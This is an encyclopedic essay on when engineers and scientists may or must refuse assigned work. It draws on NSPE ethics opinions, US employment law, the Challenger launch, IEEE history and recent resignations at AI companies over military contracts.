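# Conscientious Refusal of Assigned Tasks by Engineers and Scientists

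## What it means to refuse a task and keep the job

Task refusal means declining a specific assignment while staying employed and willing to do other work. The most familiar cases come from armies and hospitals. Objection to military service has a long history, and doctors began to refuse in large numbers when countries decriminalized abortion, as Wicclair recounts in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine*. Lawmakers wrote exemptions for those doctors in Britain in 1967 and in the United States in 1973. Few engineers or research scientists have such an exemption, though some are assigned work they think is dangerous or wrong. When an engineer declines an assignment, the manager has an employee who will neither do that assignment nor leave.

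An employee who refuses a task in this sense openly tells whoever assigned it that she will not do it. Philosophers call hidden refusal conscientious evasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of a draftee who could refuse to serve and face arrest, or could quietly dodge the draft. The workplace equivalent is a chemist who calls in sick to avoid running a test she objects to. Some philosophers hold that secrecy casts doubt on an objector's sincerity. That seems harsh on someone who might lose her income by speaking up, but a manager cannot reassign work if he does not know that someone has declined it.

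Refusing is also narrower than preventing. Wicclair separates the objector, who wants to avoid doing what he thinks is wrong, from the obstructor, who wants to stop other people from doing it. An engineer who will not run a test is refusing, but if she takes home the only key to the control room, she is obstructing.

It is harder to decide how much a refusal covers. Some doctors who will not perform an abortion will refer the patient to a colleague, while others regard the referral as taking part. Engineers face the same problem when a manager accepts their refusal and then asks them to brief a substitute. Wicclair reports seven questions from Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and ethicist who draws on the natural law tradition. They include how likely the act is to go ahead without one's help, how close one is to it in the chain of causes, and whether one would lose one's livelihood by refusing.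 On his account complicity comes in degrees, so an engineer could consistently refuse to open the valves but still hand over her notes.

### Resigning, reporting, striking, slow working, turning down an offer

An employee who resigns also gets out of the work, but she loses the job. Reporting, or whistleblowing, means telling someone who can act on the problem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organization in the course of her work and reports it. An engineer can refuse without reporting, or report without refusing: she can decline to run a test and tell nobody except her boss, or run it and write to the regulator that evening. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, gives opinions on cases. One concerned an engineer on defense work who kept pressing his employer to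 hold subcontractors to their specifications, and whose employer put him on probation. He was fighting a policy, and the board contrasted him with a group of engineers in an earlier case who had declined to work on a product they thought unsafe.

Strikers withhold their work together, usually all of it, to win something from the employer. Under US law they remain employees during the strike. *The Right to Strike*, a guide from the General Counsel's office at the National Labor Relations Board (the federal agency that oversees collective action at work), explains that employers cannot fire workers who strike for better pay or conditions but can replace them in some circumstances.

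Deliberately working slowly disguises a refusal as poor performance. When workers do it together, US law treats it as a kind of strike, because the statutory definition, quoted in *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy*, includes "any concerted slowdown." An engineer acting alone can disguise a refusal by leaving things out. NSPE's *Silent Dissent* concerns an engineer who misrepresented and omitted facts on a project. The board compared his case with an earlier one in which, if the company would not change course, the engineer's open options were to resign, report it to the authorities, or both.

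Turning down a job offer is the mildest of these acts, since no employer yet has a claim on the person's work. In NSPE's *Boycott of Public Agency Engineering Employment*, the ethics board saw "no question" that individual engineers may refuse even to consider working for an employer whose conduct they think unprofessional.

| Act | Cost to the employee | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Task refusal | Standing with the manager, possibly the job | One task late or reassigned |
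| Resigning | Salary, and any further say in the project | Everything else she did, plus the search for a successor |
| Reporting | A risk of retaliation, even if she did all her work | Investigation, bad publicity, perhaps penalties |
| Striking | Pay while it lasts, sometimes the position | The strikers' whole output |
| Slow working | Her reputation, and discipline if the manager finds out | Bad work that it does not know about |
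| Refusing an offer | The wages of that job | One candidate |

When several people refuse a task together, their refusal is harder to distinguish from a strike. The Labor Board does not protect what it calls a partial strike, which a description quoted by Landry (2016) defines as employees refusing, within a working day, "to perform part of their assigned duties" or to work the full day. According to OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law*, the Board's reason is that such workers want a condition that is "neither strike nor work", keeping an employee's pay without accepting a striker's risks. In *Vencare v. NLRB* (2003), a company that had discharged five employees who refused to see patients argued that they had been on a partial strike, and the federal appeals court declined to enforce the Board's order against the company. However, in a 2020 decision summarized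 in CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike*, the Board found that Ohio Bell employees who came to work in street clothes to protest a shortage of uniforms were not on partial strike.

In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's protection of non-union workers who had walked out together because their workplace was too cold. Oddly, a team that stays at work and refuses only the disputed task may have less protection than those workers had.

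### Four grounds and one reactor

People refuse tasks for different reasons, and the reason affects how an employer or a judge can respond. For example, a chemical engineer's manager might tell her to run a reactor test on Thursday.

In one version, the extraction fan over the reactor has failed, and she would breathe the fumes. She refuses because of the danger to herself or her co-workers, and anyone with an air monitor can check whether she is right. The NLRB guide mentions a similar real case, in which workers walked out over a defective ventilation system in a spray-painting shop. The walkout did not breach their no-strike agreement because the conditions were abnormally dangerous to health.

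Now suppose that the fan works but the plant has no permit for the test. Her ground for refusing is that the test is illegal, and she can support it by showing that no permit exists. Real cases can be less clear. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, an engineer in a government department refused to issue a permit that he thought would break environmental regulations. The state registration board had told him that he might lose his license if he prepared an unlawful permit. His department authorized it anyway, and state authorities later began an investigation. People may still disagree at the time about a ground that can be checked, but an inspector or a court can later settle the matter using a measurement or a text.

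In another version, the fan works and the permit is in order, but the engineer thinks the reaction could run away and send a toxic cloud over the nearby town. The test breaks no law, but she objects because she thinks it endangers the public, the concern that matters most in engineers' professional codes. Say she puts the chance of a release at 1 in 200 and the company's safety department puts it at 1 in 100,000. Both figures are estimates, and running the test would hardly settle the dispute, because even on her estimate it would pass without incident 199 times out of 200. In a similar dispute, over machinery that a company's engineers thought unsafe to the public, NSPE's ethics board suggested referring the question to an impartial body of experts, such as a technical society. That would give everyone a better estimate but would not remove the uncertainty.

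Finally, suppose the test is safe, lawful and harmless to the town, but the product will go into a weapon. The engineer and her manager agree on every fact about the reactor, but she thinks helping to make the weapon is wrong and he does not. Refusing lawful work on moral grounds is usually called conscientious objection. In medicine, Wicclair counts an objection as conscientious if the reason for it is a belief, religious or not, that the act is morally wrong. An official could try to find out whether the engineer is sincere, as military boards have done with conscripts, but inspecting the plant would not show whether she is right. Sometimes nobody checks even sincerity. LaFollette points out in *My Conscience May Be My Guide* that US doctors and nurses who object to abortion need only declare their objection.

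The grounds overlap. The engineer who fears for the town would probably add that it is wrong to put people at risk without their agreement, which is a moral conviction by Wicclair's test. The engineer who objects to the weapon may also be predicting who will use it and against whom. A practical way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would resolve each objection. A new fan would be enough in the fumes case, a valid permit in the illegality case, and a risk estimate that both sides trust in the town case. No change to the reactor would resolve the objection to the weapon.

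A right to refuse work is easier to establish when the grounds can be checked, because an employer who doubts the refusal can have someone look, and an employee who invents a danger runs a real risk of being caught. Legislators have therefore written statutes that protect some refusals of dangerous or unlawful work. When a refusal rests on a disputed forecast, any rule has a drawback. If every pessimistic engineer may stop a lawful test, a plant with enough engineers will rarely run one, but a rule that lets none of them do so means the people who expect things to go well always get their way, even when they are wrong.

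Reassignment also has different effects in the two cases. If a colleague runs the test instead, the colleague breathes the fumes, the permit is still missing and the town is still downwind, so the refuser's complaint is unresolved. Reassigning the weapon work gives the conscientious objector what Wicclair says she wants, which is not to take part herself. An employer can therefore satisfy her with some rescheduling, provided that someone else is able and willing to do the job, though she may still wish that nobody did it.

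### The employer's right to direct the work

In exchange for pay, an employee lets her employer decide which work she does. Within the job and the law, a manager can set the tasks, their order and who does them without having to justify each choice. Few plants could run otherwise. Many engineers accept this arrangement even when they think the manager has decided badly. The Online Ethics Center carries an account by one of the engineers who argued against the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. He quotes a NASA colleague, Ben Powers, who had told his boss where he stood and then regarded the decision as his boss's to make: "he doesn't have to give me any reasons."

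The consequences of refusing a task depend heavily on the country. In the United States the default rule is at-will employment, under which either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. The National Conference of State Legislatures describes this as the presumption in every state except Montana, which passed a law in 1987 requiring good cause for dismissals after a probationary period. An at-will employer can also change pay, hours or benefits without notice, so a manager can punish a refusal without firing the employee. Individual contracts can override the at-will rule, and union agreements usually do. Most other countries require cause for dismissal. Misconduct generally counts as cause, so disputes there are likely to be over whether a particular refusal was misconduct.

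Judges justified the at-will rule by reasoning that because workers were free to quit whenever they liked, employers should be equally free to discharge them (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 1981, in the case of a man who said that International Harvester had fired him for giving the police information about a co-worker. The court observed that large corporations had made their employees' skills more specialized and so harder to sell elsewhere. An engineer who knows one type of reactor very well is a good example of such an employee.

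Courts in most states have since recognized a public policy exception, which makes a dismissal wrongful when it offends a clear public policy. Muhl counted 43 such states in October 2000, and Thomson Reuters' *At-will employment doctrine* gives 42. The exception began in California in 1959, in the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters. The union directed him to lie to a legislative committee and fired him the day after he told the truth. A refusal to break the law is still the standard example, so the exception best fits the engineer with the missing permit. The others have less to rely on. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 1983 that a dismissed employee has no claim merely because the "conduct was praiseworthy" or the public gained from it, and NCSL notes that most states that recognize the exception look only to policies expressed in their constitutions and statutes.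 An engineer who refused for the sake of the town, or because of the weapon, could therefore be fired and have no legal claim, even if a judge admired the refusal.

People disagree about whether an employee should be able to refuse a task and keep her job. Giubilini's *Professional obligations and the demandingness of acting against one's conscience* describes a health care debate with two opposed positions and compromises between them. The debate over engineers and scientists divides in much the same way. Some hold that they may refuse work on grounds of danger, law or conscience, and that they sometimes must when the public is at serious risk. Others think an employee should state her objection and then either do the lawful work or leave. A compromise would allow refusal under conditions such as early notice and a substitute who can do the work.

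## The view that engineers may refuse, and sometimes must

People who hold this view start from the fact that engineers can know about dangers the public cannot see. A driver crossing a bridge cannot tell whether it is sound and has to trust the people who designed and inspected it. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* uses this example to explain why society expects professionals to put the public good first. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes in *Engineering ethics in practice* (2011) that an engineer's decisions can affect hundreds or thousands of people, whereas a doctor's typically affect individual patients. People cannot object to a risk they have not heard of, so if an engineer sees the danger and does the work anyway, there may be nobody else able to prevent the harm.

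Supporters also argue that engineers remain responsible when they follow orders. NSPE's ethics board considered a city engineer who noticed overflow problems at the city's disposal plants, which the city had to report to the state's water pollution authorities. The city administrator told her to report them only to him. She raised them informally with city council members, and the administrator took away her responsibility for the plants, but she never reported the problems to the state and stayed in her job. The board decided that her inaction had made her an "accessory" to what the administrator and others were doing. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers*, similarly holds engineers in the arms industry morally responsible for which weapons they develop and for whom.

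Supporters of this view think an engineer who knows of a danger has a reason to decline the work, because other people rely on her and she will share the blame for the result. When the danger is serious, they think she has a duty to decline. They reject what Deborah Johnson calls the "guns for hire" view, in which engineers should offer their skills to anyone who will pay, presumably within the law.

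### Refusing as an engineer

So far the argument would apply to any employee who knew about a danger. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, add an argument that depends on engineering being a profession. They ask the reader to imagine engineering without a shared code. The daily work would be much the same, but now and then an employer would ask an engineer to do something profitable that put other people at risk. She could refuse on personal grounds, but her employer could replace her with someone who did not object, and might "rightly treat an engineer's personal qualms as a disability", like a tendency to make mistakes. She would be under great pressure to keep her opinion to herself.

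If engineers generally put public safety first, an employer whose engineer refuses a task as unsafe will probably find that a qualified replacement refuses too. If one engineer in ten would refuse, a manager asking engineers at random will need to ask about 1.1 on average before someone agrees. If nine in ten would refuse, the manager will need to ask ten on average. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore think of a code of ethics as a contract between engineers, which makes it less likely that others will take advantage of an engineer who behaves well.

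Luegenbiehl and Davis's main example is Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters for the shuttle Challenger. The day before the 1986 launch, his engineers unanimously recommended against it because the O-rings that sealed the boosters' segments might fail in the cold, and Lund agreed with them. The Space Center wanted to launch but would not without Thiokol's approval. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and Lund changed his mind. Luegenbiehl and Davis think he should have told Mason that if the company wanted a vice-president who thought like a manager, it should not have hired an engineer.

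They also imagine Mason replying that Lund should be reasonable, because both their jobs and the company's future are at stake. The point is fair, since people may normally give extra weight to those close to them. A father may drive his child to school even though one more car on the road slightly raises the chance that somebody dies. They answer that Lund would be making an exception for himself that he could not justify to other engineers. If every engineer could approve a dangerous design whenever his job or his employer's contract was at risk, the code would fail when people most needed it.

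The argument rests on the openly stated assumption that engineers mostly do behave this way. Otherwise the code would be a "dead letter" and Lund would have to rely on his private judgment. The evidence given is that Lund's own engineers recommended against the launch because they put safety first. This evidence is thin, because it concerns one team on one day, and Lund, their vice-president, gave in.

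Davis argues in *Ethics and engineering* that people commit themselves to the profession's code when they claim to be engineers, even if they never formally agreed to it. This argument is convincing for someone who trained as an engineer and uses the title to win clients' trust, but less so for a programmer whose employer chose to put "engineer" in her job title.

None of this helps someone who objects to work that the profession has not agreed to oppose, such as the chemical engineer whose product will go into a weapon. It may even hurt her, because her objection is the kind of personal qualm an employer could treat as a disability. Her supporters need a separate argument, based on freedom of conscience. Oderberg (2018), in *Response from David Oderberg to Against Conscientious Objection in Health Care*, argues that this freedom includes a right not to be compelled by the state to act against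 one's deeply held principles. He thinks people keep this right when they enter a profession, just as they keep their freedom of expression, though he accepts that the right has limits. His argument is about health care and applies only partly to engineers, because a private company that tells an engineer to make the weapon or resign is putting pressure on her but is not the state.

Some engineers think that a moral objection can create a duty to refuse work as well as a right. Shoer (2018), in *Ethical engineering means choosing your work*, argues that front-line aerospace engineers should refuse to work on certain programs, including those involving nuclear and hypersonic weapons. He compares them with virologists, who have had to ask whether it is acceptable to make a disease deadlier in order to study it.

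### What the codes require

In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. NSPE's present Code instead requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." Most other engineering societies' codes include the same duty, according to Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*. Under NSPE's Code, engineers must also act as faithful agents of their employers and approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgment and endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

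The Code does not always use such strong wording. Engineers "shall" protect the public and serve their employers faithfully, but are only "encouraged" to follow the principles of sustainable development. In an opinion about an engineer called up by the Army Reserve, the NSPE board explained that the Code requires engineers to withdraw from a project and report it only when the public is in danger. The board also called following one's conscience "a fundamental human right that cannot be abrogated by civil or military authority." Yet it accepted that military law would in practice govern what this engineer did, since service members generally cannot resign or report to outsiders.

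Luegenbiehl and Davis describe the code that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted in 1979. It required members to protect the public's safety, health and welfare and to "speak out against abuses in these areas." Although the code did not use the word "paramount", it put the public first, because members' duties to their employers applied only when consistent with the rest of the code and their duty to the public had no such limit.

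British wording is looser. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the Engineering Council jointly state four ethical principles, including "respect for life, law and the public good." The Institution of Mechanical Engineers requires its members to work with "due regard for the welfare of the people, the organisations and the environment" they deal with. Members have to decide for themselves what to do when the organization's welfare conflicts with other people's. Hargreaves's *Matters of conscience* reports the view of Natasha McCarthy, then the Academy's head of policy, that individuals should decide for themselves whether to join a morally questionable project.

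NSPE's Code would give the chemical engineer with the reactor test fairly clear guidance in most versions of her problem. If the test is illegal, she should not approve it. If she thinks it endangers the town, she has to put the town first. She may refuse the weapon work as a matter of conscience, but she has no duty to.

The failed fan is a harder case, because it endangers her and her co-workers, who may not count as "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis raise the same doubt about the Challenger astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. If "the public" means everyone, few dangers qualify, because few fall on everyone more or less equally. If it means anyone, no engineer could build an airplane or a mountain tunnel. They reject both readings and look for some relevant feature that determines who counts. In 1954 NSPE engineers had a plainer duty to guard against conditions "dangerous or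 threatening to life, limb or property" on their own work. The drafters who left it out may have thought it redundant, or thought it too much to ask engineers to worry about their clients' employees as well.

### How the NSPE board has ruled

The board takes questions from NSPE members, other engineers, officials and the public about real and hypothetical situations. Its opinions are only guidance, but they are the most detailed attempt by an engineering society to work out when engineers have a duty to refuse.

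In the NSPE case described earlier, the government engineer's superior told him to move quickly on a permit for a planned power plant and "avoid any hang-ups" over technical issues. The engineer believed that the plant needed outside scrubbers to keep its sulphur dioxide within the limits of federal clean air law. His superior believed that mixing limestone with the coal in a fluidized boiler would remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide and meet the requirements. The engineer refused to issue the permit because he thought it would be illegal and would endanger the public. The board decided that he was right to refuse and would have been wrong to issue the permit. It also decided that he would have been wrong to withdraw from the case, because engineers who think the public is at risk should "stick to their guns."

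The engineer does not sign the permit whether he refuses or withdraws. The difference seems to be that refusing puts his professional judgment against the permit on the record, while asking to leave the case lets a colleague who will sign take over. The opinion is not entirely consistent, however, because near the end the board approves of his "decision to disassociate himself from further work on this project." The board did not think he had to report the problem, because the news media had covered it and state authorities were already investigating, so telling them would have been "a useless act."

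The board never decided who was right about the scrubbers. The engineer's duty depended on what he believed, so he would have had the same duty even if he had been mistaken. In the older case of the engineers who thought a product was unsafe, the board held that they could justifiably refuse as long as they held that view, though they would probably lose their jobs. This approach discourages engineers from signing against their judgment, but it will also delay some safe projects.

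When the public was not in danger, the board has recognized a right rather than a duty. The defense engineer whose employer put him on probation had complained about excessive costs, delays and unsatisfactory plans. The board held that he had no duty to keep campaigning or to go to the authorities, but that he was entitled to do so as a matter of personal conscience, and that he might "have to pay the price of loss of employment."

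NSPE's *Sustainability* (2023) applies the same distinction to a case about a golf course. A firm had a contract for a new resort in a semi-arid part of the southwestern United States, and an engineer there told an intern, Wasser, to sketch a traditional lawn irrigation system. Wasser refused and wrote a formal memorandum citing United Nations sustainability goals, the Code's encouragement of sustainable development, and a recent study indicating that the system would lower the water table. The board found his refusal "ethically permissible, but extreme." The firm could ethically design the system because no local rule prevented it, and Wasser had no duty to refuse because the Code requires engineers to serve their employers faithfully but only encourages sustainability. The board thought he would have done more good by taking the task and offering the client greener options, such as rainwater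 harvesting, and that he had probably lost his job by refusing.

The board treated this as a moral objection to lawful work. Wasser might have argued that the work, though lawful, endangered the public, since people in a dry region depend on groundwater. The board mentioned his study among the facts but did not discuss whether it was right. If it was, and a nearby town drew its drinking water from the same source, the case would be much more like the permit case.

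The line between conviction and duty can also move. NSPE added its first provision on sustainable development in July 2007. Before then, the board had found that an engineer need not volunteer that a commercial development could bring more traffic, noise and air pollution. In its first case after the change, it decided unanimously that an engineer had acted unethically by leaving a threat to a bird species out of a report. The board relied partly on the duty to write truthful reports, but it describes the two cases as a shift in its perspective. If NSPE's delegates changed "encouraged" to "shall" in the provision, an intern in Wasser's position might be obliged to refuse.

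NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* is a purer case of moral objection to lawful work. Engineer Z's firm was designing equipment for moving and loading live shells, bombs and missiles. The equipment would protect the soldiers who handled the weapons and let them deploy the weapons faster and more reliably. Engineer Z emailed the firm's leaders, promising to finish the project and asking to move afterwards to a team that did no munitions work. The board considered this ethical because Engineer Z acted as the firm's faithful agent by finishing, and disclosed a conflict and followed conscience by speaking up. The board would also have accepted a refusal from the start to help make the weapons more lethal. It took no position on the ethics of war, and it suggested that staying on the project might be the best way to save lives.

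The board wrote that the firm would ideally agree to the transfer, but that if it could not, Engineer Z would "likely be compelled to resign." The board therefore recognizes a right to refuse without acting unethically, but this right does not oblige the employer to accommodate the engineer. Also, if it is wrong to make killing more efficient, Engineer Z will have helped to do it by finishing the work before moving to another team. The compromise makes more sense for someone who is unsure whether the work is wrong, or who worries that leaving early would put the soldiers at risk. That risk is relevant here because Engineer Z was responsible for specifying the safety interlocks.

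### Who backs the engineer

The code often does not bind the people who give the orders. The NSPE board explains in the irrigation opinion that the Code deals with services performed by "real persons", who then set their firms' policies. The board can tell an engineer who manages others that he acted unethically, but it cannot make his firm keep someone who refuses. A dismissed engineer can use a code in court only if the judge accepts it as a source of public policy, a question at issue in the New Jersey case *Pierce v. Ortho*.

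Codes of ethics have little force even among engineers. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that societies generally do not enforce their codes, that a member who violates one is unlikely to be expelled or formally censured, and that most engineers have no license to lose. A license gives an engineer a reason for refusing that her manager will understand. The permit engineer, after asking the state board, could tell his superior that signing might end his career. Most software developers cannot give that reason. *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* (Davis, 2007) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery approved a code of ethics for software engineers in October 1998. But a manager can still give a refused task to someone who has never read the code.

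Professional societies could make up for some of this by supporting members who refuse. Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had a principal role in developing the IEEE's first code, spent years trying to get the institute to do so, and wrote an angry account of the results in the late 1990s. Members first demanded support after the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California fired three engineers in the early 1970s. The three had taken safety problems to its board of directors because their managers kept dismissing them, and several groups of investigators later confirmed their points. The IEEE filed a brief in support of their lawsuit, which was settled. The textbook chapter *Codes of conduct* states that each reportedly received $25,000, and that they had weakened their case by lying at first about their involvement. The three had reported a danger rather than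 refused a task, but engineers who refuse need the same kind of help.

In 1978 the IEEE formed a committee that could recommend support for members whose employers had punished them for following its code of ethics. The committee supported one engineer soon afterwards and then hardly anyone for 18 years. Unger blames a lack of publicity, since very few members in the early 1990s knew that the code existed. In August 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline, which received one or two calls a week. One caller said that his employer had fired him for insisting on emergency exit lights that the law required. Its volunteers told some callers that they would probably be better off dropping the matter and looking for another job.

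The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline after a year because its advisers feared lawsuits. Unger found that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants took more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and that no lawsuits had resulted. He also proposed a fund, paid for by voluntary contributions, to help engineers who got into trouble for following the code, but it stalled over worries about the IEEE's tax status. Unger was a party to this dispute, and the IEEE's lawyers presumably saw it differently. Elden also recalls the end of the hotline in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* and says that a help line at the Online Ethics Center essentially replaced it.

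This history is a problem for the claim that engineers sometimes must refuse. Luegenbiehl and Davis think that rational engineers would not accept a code that made them risk their own welfare except for some substantial good. Saving a town would surely qualify, but an engineer who expects to lose her job while a colleague does the work anyway has much less reason to accept the risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering concedes that an individual acting alone can achieve only a limited amount. It gives the example of a company that would go bankrupt if it were the only one in its industry to pay for the cleanest technology, and suggests that legislation could solve the problem by setting limits for every company. Supporters of a duty to refuse have a similar reason to want laws that protect engineers who carry it out.

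## The view that employees should do the work or leave

Other people think that an engineer who dislikes a lawful assignment should tell her manager why and then either do it or resign. Hardly anyone defends carrying out an illegal order, so the dispute is mostly about lawful work that an engineer thinks is immoral or dangerous to the public. Two employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, left over military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned because of the company's current military contracts. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left after Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and explains why in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

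### The employee agreed to the job and can resign

One argument is that an employee has agreed to do the work her employer assigns and can quit when she no longer wants to. The judges who justified the at-will rule relied on the same freedom to quit. The agreement is useful to both sides, because the engineer gets a steady salary and the company can change her tasks without renegotiating. If she keeps the salary but picks among the tasks, she has changed the agreement on her own. An engineer who objects to weapons work, for example, could have asked about it at her interview.

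This is reasonable when the company already does the work she objects to, but companies change. Turner recounts that, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, Google's 2014 agreement to buy the laboratory ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that excluded weapons work. In February 2025 Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. A scientist who joined in 2019 could have asked about weapons work and received a reassuring answer that was no longer true six years later.

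Google did announce the change, so one could say that anyone who stayed had accepted the new terms. That argument is fair to someone who could find a similar job within a month, but less fair to someone with a narrow specialism, for the reason the Illinois Supreme Court gave in 1981.

Consent also supports a weaker conclusion than "do the work or leave". An at-will employee has accepted that her manager is free to fire her if she refuses a task, but it does not follow that she should resign before he decides. He may prefer to keep her, since he would lose the rest of her work if she resigned.

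### Who decides what engineers build

Samuel Florman, an American engineer and author, compared engineers with doctors and lawyers in "Moral Blueprints", a 1978 article in Harper's. If everyone is entitled to medical care and legal representation, he asked, is it not equally important that legitimate businesses, government agencies and citizens' groups can get expert engineering advice? If so, engineers will sometimes "labor on behalf of causes in which they do not believe" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *Moral Conflicts and Full and Honest Disclosure*, 2015). He added that tolerating this makes it easier for engineers to earn a living.

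The argument assumes that the public has the authority to decide how safe products must be. Florman, in *Quotes from the Works of Samuel C. Florman*, points out that engineers do not make the laws. He says their work would be easier if citizens clearly put safety first whatever the cost, "but the people do not say this." On this reasoning, an engineer who refuses to design a lawful product because it could be safer is substituting her own choice for the public's.

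Technology executives have made similar arguments about military work. Thubron writes in *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down* that Hassabis reportedly told DeepMind staff in January 2026 that the company was right to help elected governments with work such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Dong-Ilbo's *Silicon Valley's AI ideals collide with military reality* (2026) quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir: "If a U.S. Marine wants a better rifle, we should build it." Van Roo (2026), in *Anthropic Doesn't Decide Our Military's Rules of Engagement*, argues that Anthropic, an AI company, should never have demanded to set the terms on which the Pentagon used its technology. He runs a defense AI company, so he has a stake in the answer. These arguments are about companies, but they seem to apply even more strongly to individual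 engineers, whom nobody elected.

The textbook illustrates Florman's comparison with the example of a surgeon on call at a remote hospital who finds his worst enemy on the operating table. Nobody else can operate, and most people would agree that the surgeon must, whatever he thinks of the patient.

However, the surgeon objects to the patient, not the operation. An engineer who refuses to build weapons is more like a doctor who objects to abortion. British and American law excuses many of those doctors, though some ethicists think it should not. The surgeon is also the only one available. If a colleague were on duty, the patient could still have his operation. A client's right to engineering advice is a right to get it from somebody, so it obliges a particular engineer only when nobody else suitable will do the work.

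Elected governments also don't make all the decisions that defenders of this view credit them with. A legislature that pays for a missile has decided that the country should have it, but not that a particular engineer must design the guidance system. Some countries have excused conscientious objectors even from fighting. Many engineering decisions never reach a legislature. In the example of the reactor upwind of a town, a manager decided to run the test, and no law forbade it.

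Florman held a less strict version of this view. He wrote in his article that engineers would work for causes they doubted "within the limits of conscience". The Los Angeles Times' *An Engineer Extols Virtues of a Humanistic Outlook* quotes a passage saying that engineers should follow their consciences and must also subordinate their personal views to "organizational efficiency and democratic order." This leaves engineers to work out which comes first when the two conflict. Florman also thought that a system relying on heroism was "neither stable nor efficient", which is a good reason not to depend on brave refusers to keep the public safe. Someone who wants legal protection for refusers could agree with him.

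### Colleagues' workload and mistaken objections

Refusal may also be unfair to the rest of the team. Suppose five engineers share 50 hours of unpleasant testing. If one refuses, the others do 12.5 hours each instead of 10. Some of them may object to the testing as much as she does but lack the savings to risk a quarrel with the manager, so the engineer with the most savings gets to follow her conscience while they do her share of the work.

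She can make up the hours by taking on other work that her colleagues dislike, but that does not make it fair for a colleague to breathe the fumes from the reactor with the failed fan. She should at least tell him about the fan so that he can refuse too.

The other worry is that objectors are sometimes wrong. In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thubron reports that more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned. According to SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*, Diane Greene, who was then chief executive of Google Cloud, sees the episode as a massive misunderstanding. She says that the project analyzed footage after the event to detect landmines, help with disaster recovery and identify objects, and that the Pentagon had explicitly prohibited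 fully automated offensive work. By her account, employees spread rumors that the military would use Google's AI to aim and fire weapons autonomously.

Greene was responsible for the business that held the contract, so she is not a neutral witness. She writes that, after Google left, Maven "expanded to include the offensive targeting capabilities" that Google's contract had excluded. If so, the protesters may have been wrong about the contract but fairly perceptive about where the program was going. Greene thinks Google's departure made things worse, but the protesters could answer that the Pentagon would have wanted targeting sooner or later, whichever company it hired.

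Even if objectors are often wrong, the harm they do depends on whether a refusal stops the project or only takes one person off it. Suppose any of 20 engineers could run a test that is in fact safe, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If each had a veto, the chance that at least one would block the test would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each could only decline to run the test herself, the manager would expect about one refusal and could ask one of the others.

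An engineer who refuses a task normally withholds only her own labor. Her manager can still give the work to someone who disagrees with her. The possibility that an engineer is wrong is therefore a strong reason to deny engineers a veto, but a much weaker reason to make them do the work or resign.

A correct refusal is just as easy to get around. If the test would release a toxic cloud, the manager can still ask 19 other people to run it. An engineer who wants to protect the town, and not just avoid taking part, probably has to report the danger as well.

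Some refusals do work as vetoes. The Space Center would not launch Challenger without Thiokol's approval, so if Robert Lund had held firm, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground. A refusal may also stop a project if the engineer is the only person who understands a system, or if so many engineers refuse together that the employer gives up. Mistakes do more harm in these cases, so it is reasonable to ask for a second opinion. But a job like Lund's exists largely to give someone the power to say no, and a company that wants an engineer's approval to mean something has to accept that he may withhold it.

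### Giving up influence

In *Technology and the US military* (October 2018), Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the company's bid for JEDI, a large cloud computing contract with the US Defense Department. He noted that elected and other civilian authorities control the American military, and that Microsoft had long lobbied them about surveillance and cyber weapons. He did not expect these authorities to deal wisely with AI weapons if the people who knew most about the technology "withdraw from the conversation." He thought leaving the market would reduce Microsoft's opportunity to take part in the debate.

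Greene goes further, arguing that refusing to engage "doesn't change the outcome. It removes you from it", and that the people who take over may have fewer principles. If she is right, an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon might make the weapon worse.

Smith's argument concerns what a company should do. He told Microsoft's staff that the company did not expect them to support all its positions, and that human resources would help them look for another project or team if they wanted to move "for whatever reason". He did not promise that a suitable job would be open. Still, he evidently thought that Microsoft could work for the military without requiring every employee to do so.

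The influence argument is also a problem for people who tell objectors to leave, because it usually favors refusing the task and staying. An engineer who resigns gives up her say in everything the company does. If she declines a single task instead, she may annoy her manager, but she can still review designs, argue in meetings and be there when the next contract comes up.

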